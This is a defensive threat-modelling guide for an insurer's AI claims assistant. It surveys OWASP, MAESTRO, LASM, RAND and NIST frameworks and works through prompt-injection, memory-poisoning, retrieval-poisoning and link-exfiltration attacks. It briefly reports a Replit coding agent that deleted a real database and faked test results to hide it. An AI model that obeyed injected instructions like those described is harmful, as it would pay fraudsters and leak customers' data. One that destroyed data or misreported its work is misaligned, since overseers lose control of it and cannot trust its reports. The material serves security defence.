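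MAESTRO, published in 2025 by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, offers seven ready-made layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the surrounding ecosystem of agents. OWASP calls it a comprehensive extension of STRIDE and notes that it covers ordinary application threats as well as those specific to agents. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine uses MAESTRO to answer the first of the four questions, what the team is working on, and ATLAS and the OWASP lists to answer the second, what can go wrong.

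Chu's Layered Attack Surface Model (LASM), from April 2026, also has seven layers, but it gives the model's reasoning, memory and tools a layer each and has none specifically for servers or data pipelines. LASM also classifies attacks by the delay between planting and harm: none, until later in the same session, until a later session, or unlimited. An insurer that rents its model and worries about planted notes will probably get more from LASM, but a company that runs its own servers would miss MAESTRO's infrastructure layer.

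In the table, the claims assistant's entry points follow LASM's layers.

| Layer | Entry point | Who can write to it | What the text can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation (the trained model) | Training and updates | The supplier, and people whose text is in the training data | Every decision |
| Cognitive (reasoning in progress) | Standing instructions | The insurer's developers | Every decision |
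| Memory | Case notes | The memory writer, using claimants' words | Later claims that call up the note |
| Memory | Policy documents and index | Staff, brokers, and any account that can edit the index | Every claim that matches the passage |
| Tool execution | Inbox | Anyone with an email address | Payments, outgoing email, record look-ups |
| Tool execution | Customer records | Staff, and customers who edit their own details | The same tools |
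| Coordination (other agents) | None | Nobody | Nothing |
| Ecosystem (installed components) | Software packages and connectors | Outside maintainers | Anything the assistant's account can do |
| Governance (oversight) | Log | Everyone whose text enters a prompt | What investigators see |

The team should start with the rows where a stranger can write text that could affect money or private data. The inbox is an obvious one, but customer records are easier to overlook because they look like the insurer's own data. If customers can edit their contact details online, one could type an instruction into the address field, and the assistant would read it as a reply from an internal system.

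Chu calls this mismatch "principal trust inversion". Agents are supposed to give most weight to their developer, then to the operator, then to the user, and least to material from their surroundings, but in practice most treat that material as highly trustworthy. The survey attributes every documented attack on the tool layer to this inversion. That is one author's reading of the papers, and no second person checked the coding. The idea still gives a team a quick test for each row of the map. A row needs a control if the least trusted person who can write there can reach the most powerful tool.

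### Can a control at one layer catch an attack at another?

Chu also claims that a control at one layer is no help against an attack at another. Let *d* be a control that reads only the data of layer *i*, and let *a* be an attack whose payload the attacker introduces only into the data of layer *j*. The two kinds of data do not overlap, so Chu argues that the control receives the same input whether or not the attack takes place. It follows that

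P(*d* detects or blocks *a*) = P(baseline),

where the baseline is the chance of detecting the attack without *d*.

The weak step is the one about identical input. The conditions specify where the attacker puts the payload, but an agent then carries text from one layer to the next, along with its effects. In one of Chu's own examples, a customer sends a helpdesk agent a PDF with a tiny line of text telling the agent to remember that a certain user's refunds above $500 need no verification. The agent saves this to memory and replies normally. Six weeks later it approves a fraudulent refund of $2,000. Both sessions' logs look routine, so a monitor that examines one session at a time will miss the attack. But if the payment software required a person to approve every refund above $500, that person could stop this one, even though the rule doesn't involve checking the agent's memory.

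Chu could reply that the claim concerns attacks that stay in one layer, while the refund attack crosses several. The mathematics would then hold, but the claim would leave out most of what an insurer fears, because an attack on an agent usually causes damage through an action the agent takes. Chu acknowledges that dangerous attacks often span layers.

A filter on incoming email cannot detect someone editing the document index directly. For each control, the team should therefore record what data the control inspects and check that the threat would be visible in that data before any harm occurs.

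The survey is more convincing as a guide to where little has been published. Chu sorted 116 papers by layer and delay, making 144 assignments because some papers fitted more than one category. Only nine assignments (6.3%) were for attacks on the top three layers (other agents, installed components and oversight) that take effect beyond a single session. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests delayed attacks at any layer. The search left out most conference talks, vendor advisories and red-team reports, so practitioners may know more than the count suggests. A team whose system has a memory should not assume that delayed attacks are unlikely because few are listed.

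### The decision tree

Once the team has the map, it can go through the decision tree in OWASP's AI Exchange. The tree covers deliberate attacks on the parts of a system that are specific to AI. OWASP leaves wrong answers, bias and ordinary break-ins to other guidance.

The first question is whether the model is generative. If it is, direct prompt injection applies wherever an attacker can supply input and the output could do harm, and indirect prompt injection applies wherever the system puts untrusted material into a prompt. The claims assistant meets both conditions, and T1 is already on the list.

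Next, the team determines who trains the model. A company that trains or fine-tunes its own model has to consider intruders who tamper with the training data or the model, and outsiders who steal the model or recover private data from it. The insurer doesn't train or fine-tune a model, so the team removes these entries. The supplier might still deliver a model that someone has already corrupted, so that threat stays on the insurer's list, with the supplier named as the owner of the controls. OWASP advises customers to require the supplier to apply any control that they cannot apply themselves, and to verify the evidence.

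Similarly, when the supplier hosts the model, the supplier has to prevent tampering with the running model, but customers' data leaves the insurer's systems unencrypted because the model must receive its input in readable form. OWASP suggests asking the supplier what it logs, how long it keeps the data and whether the customer can turn logging off.

The team then lists everything the system adds to the model's input. For the claims assistant, that means policy clauses, case notes and standing instructions. OWASP calls such material augmentation data, and warns that attackers may alter it to steer the model, or steal it from storage. OWASP tells teams to treat it like training data when they consider leaks. Part of what the insurer struck out earlier therefore applies again, because a confidential clause in the document store can still appear in an answer.

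If the model sorts cases into categories, as a spam or fraud filter does, the team also considers evasion, in which someone misleads the model with false data rather than instructions. OWASP uses motive to decide whether this threat is real. A patient normally has no reason to fool a system that diagnoses skin disease from photographs, unless a faked condition would bring compensation. Claimants always have a financial motive, so the insurer keeps evasion, such as editing a photograph of a damaged car, on its list.

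If the model can trigger actions, this adds no new entry to the list but makes the existing ones more serious. The claims assistant can make payments, so each way of misleading it is also a way of taking money. The last main question is whether any of those actions can send data to an outsider.

Among the smaller checks, OWASP tells every team to guard against resource exhaustion, in which someone drives up costs or blocks the service by overusing the model. If the model produces text, the team also has to consider whether that text could carry something harmful into the program that displays it.

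The team records each entry it drops, including the four from the agentic navigator, along with the reason and the change that would make the entry relevant again.

| Entry | Why it falls away | What would bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with the insurer's training data | The insurer trains no model | Fine-tuning a model on past claims |
| Recovering training data from answers | The insurer has no training data | The same change |
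| Model theft | The model belongs to the supplier | Training a model of its own |
| Attacks through generated code | No tool runs code | Adding a tool that runs scripts |
| Rogue agents and the navigator's two other multi-agent threats | The assistant works alone | Connecting it to a repair firm's booking agent |

### The lethal trifecta

The question about sending data out concerns one part of the lethal trifecta, which combines attacker-controlled text, access to sensitive data and a way to send data out. If any one of the three is missing, an attempt to leak data fails.

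This can justify striking out a threat. OWASP describes a company that worries only about leaks and whose agent has no way to send anything out. Indirect injection is possible there in theory, but the company does not need to treat it as a risk. The insurer cannot use the same argument, because it also worries about payments, and T1 costs it money even if no data leaks.

Teams often overlook the third ingredient, because a system can send data without having a tool for it. Suppose an injected instruction makes a chatbot include an image in its answer, with a customer's account number in the image's web address. When the reader's browser fetches the image, it sends the account number to the attacker's server. OWASP points out that a retrieval system with no tools can therefore have the full trifecta if its answers appear somewhere that displays images or links.

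The insurer cannot remove the first ingredient, because the assistant's job is to read email from strangers. It can reduce the second by having the customer database return only the record of the person whose claim is open. A leak would then expose one person's details rather than the whole customer file. The database has to enforce this limit rather than the model. The assistant needs the third ingredient, outgoing email, but not the unrestricted use of it that it has now.

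### Two new threats

The fourth threat comes from combining the tree's question about added input with the map's entry for policy documents. Brokers can upload documents, and each one can affect any claim that matches it.

> T4: A dishonest broker who can upload policy documents and has a client with an open claim can add a document with a false clause that the assistant retrieves and applies, which leads to payments that the client's real policy does not cover, negatively impacting the insurer's money and the correctness of its claim decisions.

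The false clause in T4 can be an ordinary sentence saying that the policy covers accidental damage to phones. It needs no hidden instruction, so a filter that looks for prompt injection would find nothing. Retrieval software will not catch it either, because it ranks passages by relevance, not accuracy. Chu notes that a sufficiently relevant planted document will consistently outrank legitimate ones. The £500 limit applies to each payment, so the clause can cause repeated losses until someone removes it.

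To prevent T4, the insurer could have an employee approve each upload before the software indexes it, and restrict each search to the contract the claimant bought. To detect it, the insurer could regularly compare the store and its index with the signed contracts.

The fifth threat comes from the trifecta. A dishonest claimant could trick the assistant into including another customer's data in its reply. The insurer might restrict outgoing email to the address registered on the claim and limit record look-ups to that claimant. An attack would still be possible through documents that honest claimants forward but other people wrote.

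> T5: A fraudster who knows that a customer will forward a document to the claims inbox, such as a repair invoice, can hide instructions in it that make the assistant put the customer's data into the address of a link or image in its reply. When the customer opens the email or clicks the link, the data goes to the fraudster's server. This harms customers' privacy and their trust in the insurer.

The email in T5 goes to the right person and may contain only that person's own data, so both restrictions work as planned, but the data still escapes. A better control is for the mail software to remove images and every web address that does not lead to the insurer's own pages, including addresses written as plain text, since many mail programs turn these into links. An alert whenever the software removes an address would reveal attempts as well as successes.

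No single OWASP catalogue leads to all five of the insurer's threats. The table shows the closest entries.

| Threat | AI Exchange decision tree | LLM Top 10 (2026) | *Agentic AI* navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1: hidden instruction in an attachment | Indirect prompt injection | Prompt injection | Tool misuse |
| T2: forged approval from a handler | None | None | Identity spoofing |
| T3: payment that nobody can trace | None | None | Repudiation and untraceability |
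| T4: poisoned policy document | Augmentation data manipulation | Data and model poisoning | Left mostly to the LLM Top 10 |
| T5: data leaving through a link | Lethal trifecta | Sensitive information disclosure, improper output handling | Tool misuse |

The table also shows why a team should work through the whole of a ranked list. Improper output handling, which is how the data gets out in T5, is ranked last of ten. The ranking is based on applications in general, so it doesn't reflect one insurer's unrestricted email.

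### Past attacks and box-ticking

Critics object that a catalogue records past attacks, so a team that relies on it does not prepare for new ones. They also say that a long list encourages people to check off entries without thinking.

The first complaint is only partly right about the current catalogues. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduced a label for the evidence behind each technique. "Feasible" means that it has worked in research, "demonstrated" that it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" that an attacker has used it in a real incident. Many techniques can therefore be listed before any attacker has tried them, and a team that keeps only the realized ones creates the problem the critics describe. OWASP ranked prompt injection first despite a thin record of incidents, which also suggests that the lists include expected attacks as well as past ones. Neither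 the labels nor the ranking helps with an attack that nobody has thought of. OWASP concedes that no one can list in advance every path an agent with many tools might take, so it also calls for controls while the system is running.

Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) suggests that a catalogue can help prevent box-ticking. In the consultancy's experience, teams without a shared vocabulary overlook security risks or reduce them to a "checkbox exercise", and ATLAS can supply that vocabulary. This is a practitioner's impression rather than a measured result, and a shared vocabulary can still leave a team with little more than labels. The catalogues also do not always apply their labels well. Under supply chain attacks, OWASP lists an incident in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a real database and produced false test results to hide the failure. The account mentions no attacker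 and no tampered component.

A better defence is that the catalogues' own publishers ask for more than box-ticking. OWASP wants a team to establish whether a threat applies in theory, how it could realistically happen and what the impact would be, and ticking a box establishes only the first of these. A team could tick "identity spoofing" without ever discovering that claims handlers email their approvals to the inbox, which makes T2 possible. The team has to learn that from the map or from the handlers.

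Catalogues also go out of date quickly. ATLAS had 33 case studies in version 5.0.0 (2025) and 57 by May 2026. The insurer should therefore note on its threat list which edition it used, and when the next edition appears, review the new entries and recheck the struck-out ones.

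## Starting from the attacker

Diagrams and catalogues show what could happen to a system. Another approach starts with the people who might attack it, and treats a threat as worth the team's time only if someone has the motive and means to carry it out.

The best argument for starting from the attacker is that every control takes money or slows honest users down, and researchers have demonstrated many more attacks than anyone would profit from. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue that many attacks on machine learning do not justify the expense of hardening the model, because an attack is unlikely or a measure outside the model works better. In the 2023 version of the paper, they reviewed supposedly real-world attacks, most of them from MITRE ATLAS. They discounted some because a real attacker would not have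 achieved their goal, and others because academics had attacked a product without malice, leaving it unclear who else would want to. They also describe cases where a company does need a hardened model.

Attackers have limited resources too. If hiding an instruction in an invoice takes more effort than the £480 is worth, a dishonest claimant will try something else, even though the attack still works in principle. A control can therefore succeed without making the attack impossible, but a team can tell when it has done enough only if it knows who its attackers are.

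### Profiling an actor

A profile covers seven attributes. The table lists them for a dishonest claimant and for a fraud ring that takes out policies under false names.

| Attribute | Question | Dishonest claimant | Fraud ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | What would count as success? | One payment that is not due | A steady income from such payments |
| Access | Which entry points can they use? | The inbox and their own customer record | The same, under many names |
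| Knowledge | What do they know about the system? | Whatever its replies reveal | Notes from many attempts |
| Skill | What can they do unaided? | Edit a PDF | Write software that produces claims |
| Budget | What can they spend before the attack pays? | Almost nothing | Premiums on many policies, and bribes |
| Patience | How long can they wait? | Weeks | Months |
| Tolerance of being caught | What would discovery cost them? | Their policy, perhaps a conviction | One false identity |

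An attacker may want something other than money. Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, give the example of a hostile journalist who wants a model to produce a false statement. They sort attackers' goals into obtaining secrets such as the system's instructions, obtaining people's private data, causing wrong or harmful output, and slowing the service or making it unavailable.

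Teams tend to underestimate the attacker's knowledge. Verma and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment on a fictional food delivery service, in which researchers simply asked the assistant to describe its internal functions and it did so completely. The insurer should assume that a determined claimant can find out which tools its assistant has.

An attacker's patience matters most when the system has a memory. The refund attack in Chu's survey took six weeks to succeed, which would not suit someone who needs money within days. An attacker's willingness to risk being caught affects how many attempts they make. Injections often fail, and a claimant using their real name and bank account can't risk sending many suspicious emails.

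### Who can reach what

| Actor | Possible goal | Entry points in the claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous user | A prank, or an embarrassing reply to publish | Inbox |
| Paying customer | A payment that is not due | Inbox, with an open claim; their own customer record; case notes, through the memory writer |
| Author of content the assistant reads | Payments, or customers' data | Documents that customers forward; for brokers, the policy store |
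| Insider | Bribes, revenge | Claims database for handlers; policy store for the staff who maintain it; standing instructions and log for developers |
| Supplier or maintainer of a software package | A way into many companies at once | Model updates, packages, connectors |
| Organised criminals | Repeated payments, data to sell | Whatever they can buy, steal or bribe their way into |
| State service | Records on particular people | The same, and possibly the model supplier's own systems |

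Organised criminals and state services can get into the system only by taking out a policy, stealing a broker's password or recruiting an employee. The team should therefore record who each attacker is and whether they would use a customer's, broker's or employee's access.

People who write content the assistant reads are the easiest to forget, because they may never use the assistant themselves. A list of the insurer's account holders would leave out the repair firm whose invoice a customer forwards to the assistant.

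A supplier may cause harm without being hostile. Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Middle*, warn that attackers can reach a business through compromised plugins that its developers use. The plugin's maintainer may also be a victim in such a case. They also mention a fault in ChatGPT's open-source components that exposed users' names, email addresses and payment details. A team that considered only people with a motive to attack could have missed this fault.

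### Levels of access

Verma and colleagues order attacks by the access they require, from least to most. They classify each attack by the highest level of access it needs at any point in planning or execution.

| Level | What the attacker can use | In the claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Application input | Text that a user supplies | An email to the inbox |
| The model's programming interface | Its settings, stored embeddings, and substitute models to practise on | The insurer's developers; anyone who rents the same model could rehearse on it |
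| Data added to the prompt | Retrieved documents, databases, web pages, tools | Attachments, policy documents, case notes |
| The model itself | Weights (the numbers it learned in training), training data and training method | The model's supplier |

They expect anyone to be able to attack at the first level, but the second takes some programming. Attacks on the model itself are more likely to come from insiders or states.

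The order doesn't fit every system. It ranks data added to the prompt above the programming interface, but the insurer's assistant adds email attachments to its prompts, so anyone with an email address can supply that data. T1, the hidden instruction in an invoice, is a third-level attack but needs no more access than a first-level one. The levels describe attacks well, but the team still has to check its own entry points to find out how hard each level is to reach.

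### RAND's capacity classes

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, grades attackers' strength in five operational capacity classes, OC1 to OC5. The classes draw on interviews with 32 experts from government, security firms and AI companies.

| Class | Typical operations |
|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists, and more experienced hackers who attack at random |
| OC2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
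| OC3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | Operations between OC3 and OC5 in capability |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state services |

RAND wrote its five classes for the theft of model weights, which would let a thief run the model. Its report therefore focuses on break-ins, spying and bribery, and covers prompt injection only where it makes a system run code. The insurer rents its model, so it has no weights to steal. It also can't reuse RAND's feasibility scores, which estimate how likely a single operation is to help a thief get closer to an average technology company's weights. The classes themselves are easier to reuse. RAND later applied them to the theft of AI companies' research insights, in a report that calls its framework descriptive rather than prescriptive.

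RAND's scale is also a poor fit for staff. It combines funding, expertise, workforce, existing access and infrastructure into a single ranking, in which each class has all the abilities of those below it. An angry claims handler falls into OC3 alongside famous criminal gangs, despite having a login and perhaps no hacking skill. RAND acknowledges that the scale simplifies and that OC3 is especially mixed. The insurer should record access and skill separately, as in the profile above, and keep RAND's classes for outsiders who would have to break in.

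### What real attackers used to do

Researchers studying attacks on machine learning long assumed a more sophisticated attacker than most companies faced. Many of their papers used gradients, which show how a small change to each part of an input would alter a model's output. An attacker can use gradients to find the changes that fool the model most efficiently, but calculating them normally requires access to the model's internals.

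In 2022 the gap between research and practice was wide. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) pointed to abundant evidence that real attackers used simple tactics. They said that security practitioners had therefore given low priority to defences against the algorithmic attacks that researchers studied, and they called for threat models that take the attacker's costs into account. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* compared the six most studied attacks with the experience of 271 practitioners. It found that all six could apply in industry, but that researchers often assumed that attackers had information that real attackers seldom have.

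In some fields little has changed. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a system. Attackers can also do without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that a practical attacker would make random changes to a file and keep whichever worked best.

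Language models have made it possible to attack a model directly with simple tactics. For example, an attacker can tell the model that a manager has approved a payment, which requires no mathematics. The finding that attackers prefer simple methods may still hold, but it no longer justifies a company with a language model postponing its defences.

Gradients have also become easier to use. Verma and colleagues describe how researchers in 2023 used gradients from freely available models to produce strings of text that broke those models' safety training. The researchers found that the strings also worked on ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, so they didn't need access to the internals of those products. However, the strings can look like gibberish, which makes them easy to filter out and more conspicuous than a plain sentence.

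### What real attackers do now

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for indirect prompt injections on the public web. Google searched an archive that adds two to three billion pages a month for well-known injection phrases. It then used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each passage and reviewed the results manually. Most of the suspicious text was harmless writing about prompt injection. The real attempts were mainly pranks, instructions to AI summarisers, efforts to keep AI agents away, and self-promotion by businesses. These businesses had the same motive as the companies that Microsoft caught planting advertising in AI assistants' memories.

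Google found only a few attempts to steal data, and these looked like experiments by the websites' own authors. Malicious attempts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though Google doesn't give the number of pages behind that percentage.

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes attackers with a clearer financial motive. One scam advertisement for "military glasses" contained hidden text telling an AI reviewer to approve it, and the page included 24 separate attempts to get this instruction through. Attackers used other pages to try to make agents buy a subscription or delete a database. Most of the prompts relied on tactics that fraudsters use on people, such as claiming authority or presenting the request as a routine test.

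Unit 42's conclusion that criminals are actively using indirect injection as a weapon is compatible with Google's report of limited sophistication, though it sounds more alarming. Both groups found attempts, and Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack got past an ad reviewer in actual use. It rates severity by what the attacker wanted, because defenders have little information about which techniques succeed. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells protection against these attacks, so Unit 42's evidence of attempts deserves more weight than its wording.

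The scam advertisement is the closest match to the insurer's problem, because someone could make money if an AI system approves what it should reject. But neither study covers private email, and neither does a third by the security company Forcepoint. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes that study as a search of the public web that also used known phrases. All of these searches could miss an attack that uses new wording. The insurer's best evidence about T1 will come from its own logs of payments and failed payment requests.

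The insurer also needs to distinguish attacks on AI systems from attacks that use AI. If a fraudster uses a chatbot to write a convincing letter to a human claims handler, the target is the handler, and the team learns nothing about the assistant's weaknesses. An AI-generated photograph of a dented car belongs in both groups if the fraudster sends it to the assistant. When reading a report about "AI attacks", the team should ask who or what the attacker was trying to mislead. Otherwise, it could mistake a large number of AI-written phishing emails for evidence that criminals are injecting prompts.

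### The actors and the insurer's threats

The team can now compare its actors with the five threats on its list. In the table, "Yes" means the actor has both the access to carry out the threat and a good reason to. "Little gain" means the actor has the access but little reason, and "No access" means the actor would need someone else's help.

| Actor | T1: hidden instruction | T2: forged approval | T3: untraceable payment | T4: poisoned policy document | T5: data leaving through a link |
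|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous user | No access | Little gain | No access | No access | Yes |
| Customer with a claim | Yes | Yes | Yes | No access | Little gain |
| Repair firm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No access | Yes |
| Broker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claims handler | Little gain | Yes | Little gain | No access | Little gain |
| Supplier or package maintainer | Little gain | Little gain | Little gain | Little gain | Little gain |
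| Organised criminals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State service | Little gain | Little gain | Little gain | Little gain | Yes |

These are judgements, some of them debatable. An anonymous user can forge an approval but has no claim to collect on. The model's supplier already sees every prompt, and a hostile maintainer whose code runs inside the insurer's systems has quicker ways to steal than through a £480 claim. A state service might want to know where a particular customer lives.

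Brokers stand out because they have both a reason and a way to carry out all five threats. The diagram and the catalogue both led the team to brokers' uploads, but the team didn't compare brokers with anyone else when using either one.

The handler's row is odd for a different reason. Handlers have more power over payments than anyone outside the company, yet only T2 seems worth their trouble, as a way to put the blame on a colleague. A dishonest handler has no need to trick the assistant when they can log in and approve the claim. The list therefore lacks the threat that suits them best:

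> T6: A claims handler who has taken a bribe from a fraudster and can log in to the claims database can approve false claims. The assistant then pays those claims, including ones above £500, so the insurer loses money and its claim decisions are incorrect.

T6 defeats controls that the team planned for other threats. The payment software checks for an approval in the database, and there is one. The insurer accepts approvals only from handlers who have logged in, and the bribed handler has logged in. Notifying handlers of approvals made in their name would only alert the bribed handler. The £500 limit does not help, because it applies only to payments without human approval.

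To prevent T6, the insurer could assign claims to handlers at random, so that a fraudster can't choose who decides, and require a second approval for larger sums. To detect it, the insurer could look for handlers who keep approving payments to the same bank account or repair firm. None of these controls involves AI. Experts interviewed by RAND generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, and RAND lists bribery among the ways to steal model weights. Verma and colleagues' levels of access don't cover T6, because the handler never touches the model or its input.

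### One threat, two ratings

T1 shows how much a rating can depend on the actor. Suppose one attempt in four gets a payment of £480. An ordinary customer who tries it once costs the insurer £120 on average, and risks losing their cover and getting a criminal record. The insurer might reasonably rate this threat low.

Now suppose a fraud ring takes out 100 policies in false names, pays a first premium of £60 on each, and makes one attempt per policy. The premiums cost £6,000 and twenty-five payments bring in £12,000, so the ring profits by £6,000 and can start again with new names. The team would have to rate this version much higher, even though the attack is identical.

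The sums also show what a control has to achieve. With a £60 premium and a £480 payment, the ring breaks even when one attempt in eight succeeds. If the insurer reduced the success rate to one in ten, the ring would lose £1,200 per hundred policies and would probably look for another insurer. The same reduction might not deter a customer who already pays the premium for honest reasons, because they have no extra costs to recover. Fear of being caught is more likely to stop that customer.

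The team should therefore give T1 two ratings on the threat list, one for each actor, and note which controls matter for each. The £500 limit is reasonably effective against a single customer. Against a ring, the insurer needs software that compares claims and flags those that share a bank account, repair firm or invoice wording.

### When the guesses go stale

Critics object that nobody can predict motives for long. Customers who have never cheated may start to when money is tight, and a business with no enemies can make some after a bad news story. Published incidents don't remove this uncertainty. RAND warns that known attacks are only some of those that occur, especially among more advanced operations.

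They also say that AI tools now give weak attackers strong skills, so a profile of a "low-skilled" claimant could be out of date within months. Google expects injection attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, partly because attackers have begun to automate their work with AI agents. That is a forecast, but using AI to automate attacks is an established technique. Verma and colleagues describe researchers using one language model to write attacks on another as early as 2022.

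AI may threaten the insurer more by increasing the volume of attacks than by making attackers more skilled. A beginner could already attempt T1, which takes one hidden sentence, or T2, which takes a forged email. AI would be more useful to the fraud ring, which could produce a hundred different invoices instead of copying one that the insurer might recognise.

The best reply to both objections is to assess access without guessing at motive. OWASP asks what a model can read, disclose, modify or trigger, and with whose privileges. The team can answer by inspecting the system, and the answer stays true until the system changes, whatever anyone intends. On the threat list, the team can record access as a fact and motive as a dated opinion. It would remove a threat only when nobody has the necessary access, and use motive to prioritise the rest.

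This gives up part of the original position, since a threat without a plausible attacker now stays on the list at low priority. Keeping it there takes little effort, and the team can raise its rating when the evidence changes.

Bribery complicates the reply, because an attacker who has a motive but no access can buy access from a handler. The team can't tell from inspecting the system whether a handler would take £2,000 from a stranger, but it can find out how much money one handler can release without a colleague seeing it. It can then set that limit on the assumption that a handler will eventually accept a bribe.

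## Starting from the harm to be prevented

Every threat on the insurer's list so far involves someone acting dishonestly. An honest claimant can also lose money if the assistant gets their policy wrong, and a team that thinks only about attackers has little reason to ask how that might happen. The team can avoid this gap by first deciding what it must protect and what the system must never do, then working back to whatever could cause the harm, whether deliberate or not.

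There are far fewer harms than causes, so the insurer could list in an afternoon the outcomes it most wants to prevent. Controls close to the harm also work against causes that nobody has listed. A cap on the total paid per claim limits the loss whether the cause is hidden text, a forged email or a smudged invoice.

A team can also start this work before it has a system to diagram. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) recommends beginning before engineers have made their main design decisions. At that stage the team can still ask whether to build a feature at all. Microsoft similarly advises teams building AI systems to rethink a feature, rather than accept the risk by default, if they cannot defend it without unacceptable harm to the people it affects.

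### Assets beyond money and data

Microsoft's list of assets for AI systems includes users' safety, their trust in the system, the integrity of prompts and the integrity of an agent's actions. A companion page from Microsoft adds the correctness of responses. Microsoft says that teams often under-protect abstract assets such as trust and correctness, and that failures there do the most lasting damage. It gives no figures, but the first claim is easy to believe because a customer's loss of trust, unlike a wrong payment, does not appear in the insurer's accounts.

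The team can make these assets easier to protect by writing down what would count as damage to them. For correctness, the insurer could track the share of sampled decisions that an experienced handler would reverse. For trust, it could track how many customers dispute a decision or cancel their policy after receiving one.

### What the assistant must never do

Microsoft also wants teams to ask, "What actions should this system never take?" Its reasoning is that some risks are unacceptable whatever the benefit. The insurer might settle on three boundaries:

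1. The assistant must never make a payment that is not due.
2. It must never send one customer's data to anyone else.
3. It must never tell a claimant that their policy does not cover a loss when it does.

None of these names an attacker or a cause. Leveson and Thomas advise leaving causes out at this stage, because a team that names one early tends to overlook others.

So far these are only aims, and a model that sometimes makes mistakes cannot guarantee that they are met. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn such aims into rules that software can check. Its example is an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting, so the agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues. There is no attacker,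 and reading a calendar and sending an email are harmless on their own.

The researchers start from the loss of privacy and derive a requirement that notification emails leave out private information unless the user authorises it. They then turn this requirement into a rule that software outside the agent enforces by blocking any email containing data that should be kept private from its recipient. Other rules can require an action, let the agent act without asking the user, or make it ask first.

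They tested the idea on a formal model of the agent and its tools. The analysis quickly found sequences of steps that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but found none among all the sequences up to a set length when the rules were in place. This result is preliminary because it comes from a model rather than a running agent, and it relies on someone labelling the data correctly.

The insurer can write similar rules, but each leaves something unsettled.

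| The assistant must never | Rule that software can enforce | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Make a payment that is not due | Pay only on an open claim, and cap the total per claim | Whether the loss really happened |
| Send a customer's data to anyone else | Block emails that contain another customer's records | Whether the address on file still belongs to the customer |
| Wrongly refuse cover | Send no refusal until a handler confirms it | Whether the handler reads the policy |

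### Harm without an attacker

Microsoft describes three forms of accidental misuse, in which people cause or suffer harm without bad intent. Some users overestimate the system and treat its output as expert judgement. A claimant who gets a confident refusal may assume that an assessor has studied the claim. Others use the system for something it wasn't designed to do, or assume safeguards that don't exist. For example, a customer might email the claims inbox to ask whether the policy will cover a repair, then spend £450 because of the reply.

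Overreliance, the remaining form, occurs when people accept wrong or incomplete answers. Microsoft blames this mainly on designs that make errors hard to spot. For example, a claims handler who sees only the assistant's summary of a policy cannot tell if the summary omits a clause.

A purely adversarial threat model misses all three because it starts with an adversary's identity and goals. These cases have no adversary, and everyone may want the right outcome. Testers who only imitate fraudsters will try to get money out of the assistant, but they have no reason to check whether it refuses a valid claim.

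A Canadian case shows how ordinary such a failure can be. In November 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued their ticket, but the airline did not accept applications after travel. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rule, and Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the rule there. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

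The Air Canada case suggests that "misuse" can be an unfair word. The tribunal member found that Moffatt had relied on the chatbot reasonably and had no way of knowing that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. The insurer should therefore not count on a link to the full policy to make up for a wrong refusal. The case is not evidence about language models in particular, because Air Canada did not explain what kind of chatbot it was.

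### Published lists of harms

*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024), usually called NIST AI 600-1, gives teams a wider set of harms to consider. It applies NIST's voluntary guidance on AI risk to generative AI. The public draft covered risks "novel to or exacerbated by" the technology, so a risk could qualify whether or not anyone intended the harm. The categories below appear in the contents list in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*, and the questions apply them to the claims assistant.

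| Category in NIST AI 600-1 | Question for the claims assistant |
|---|---|
| Confabulation (confident false statements) | Could it quote a policy clause that does not exist? |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Could it insult a claimant, or tell someone to enter a fire-damaged building? |
| Harmful bias and homogenization | Does it refuse more valid claims in Welsh than in English? |
| Human-AI configuration | Would a handler notice a mistake in its summary? |
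| Information integrity | Could a claimant pass on its false account of the policy as the insurer's official position? |

The same contents list includes environmental impacts, which the insurer may decide to deal with elsewhere. Leveson and Thomas advise recording any loss that a team deliberately excludes, so that others can challenge the decision.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), risks can grow when an organisation licenses data or models from someone else, as the insurer does. The law firm lists extra human review, documentation and management oversight among NIST's suggestions.

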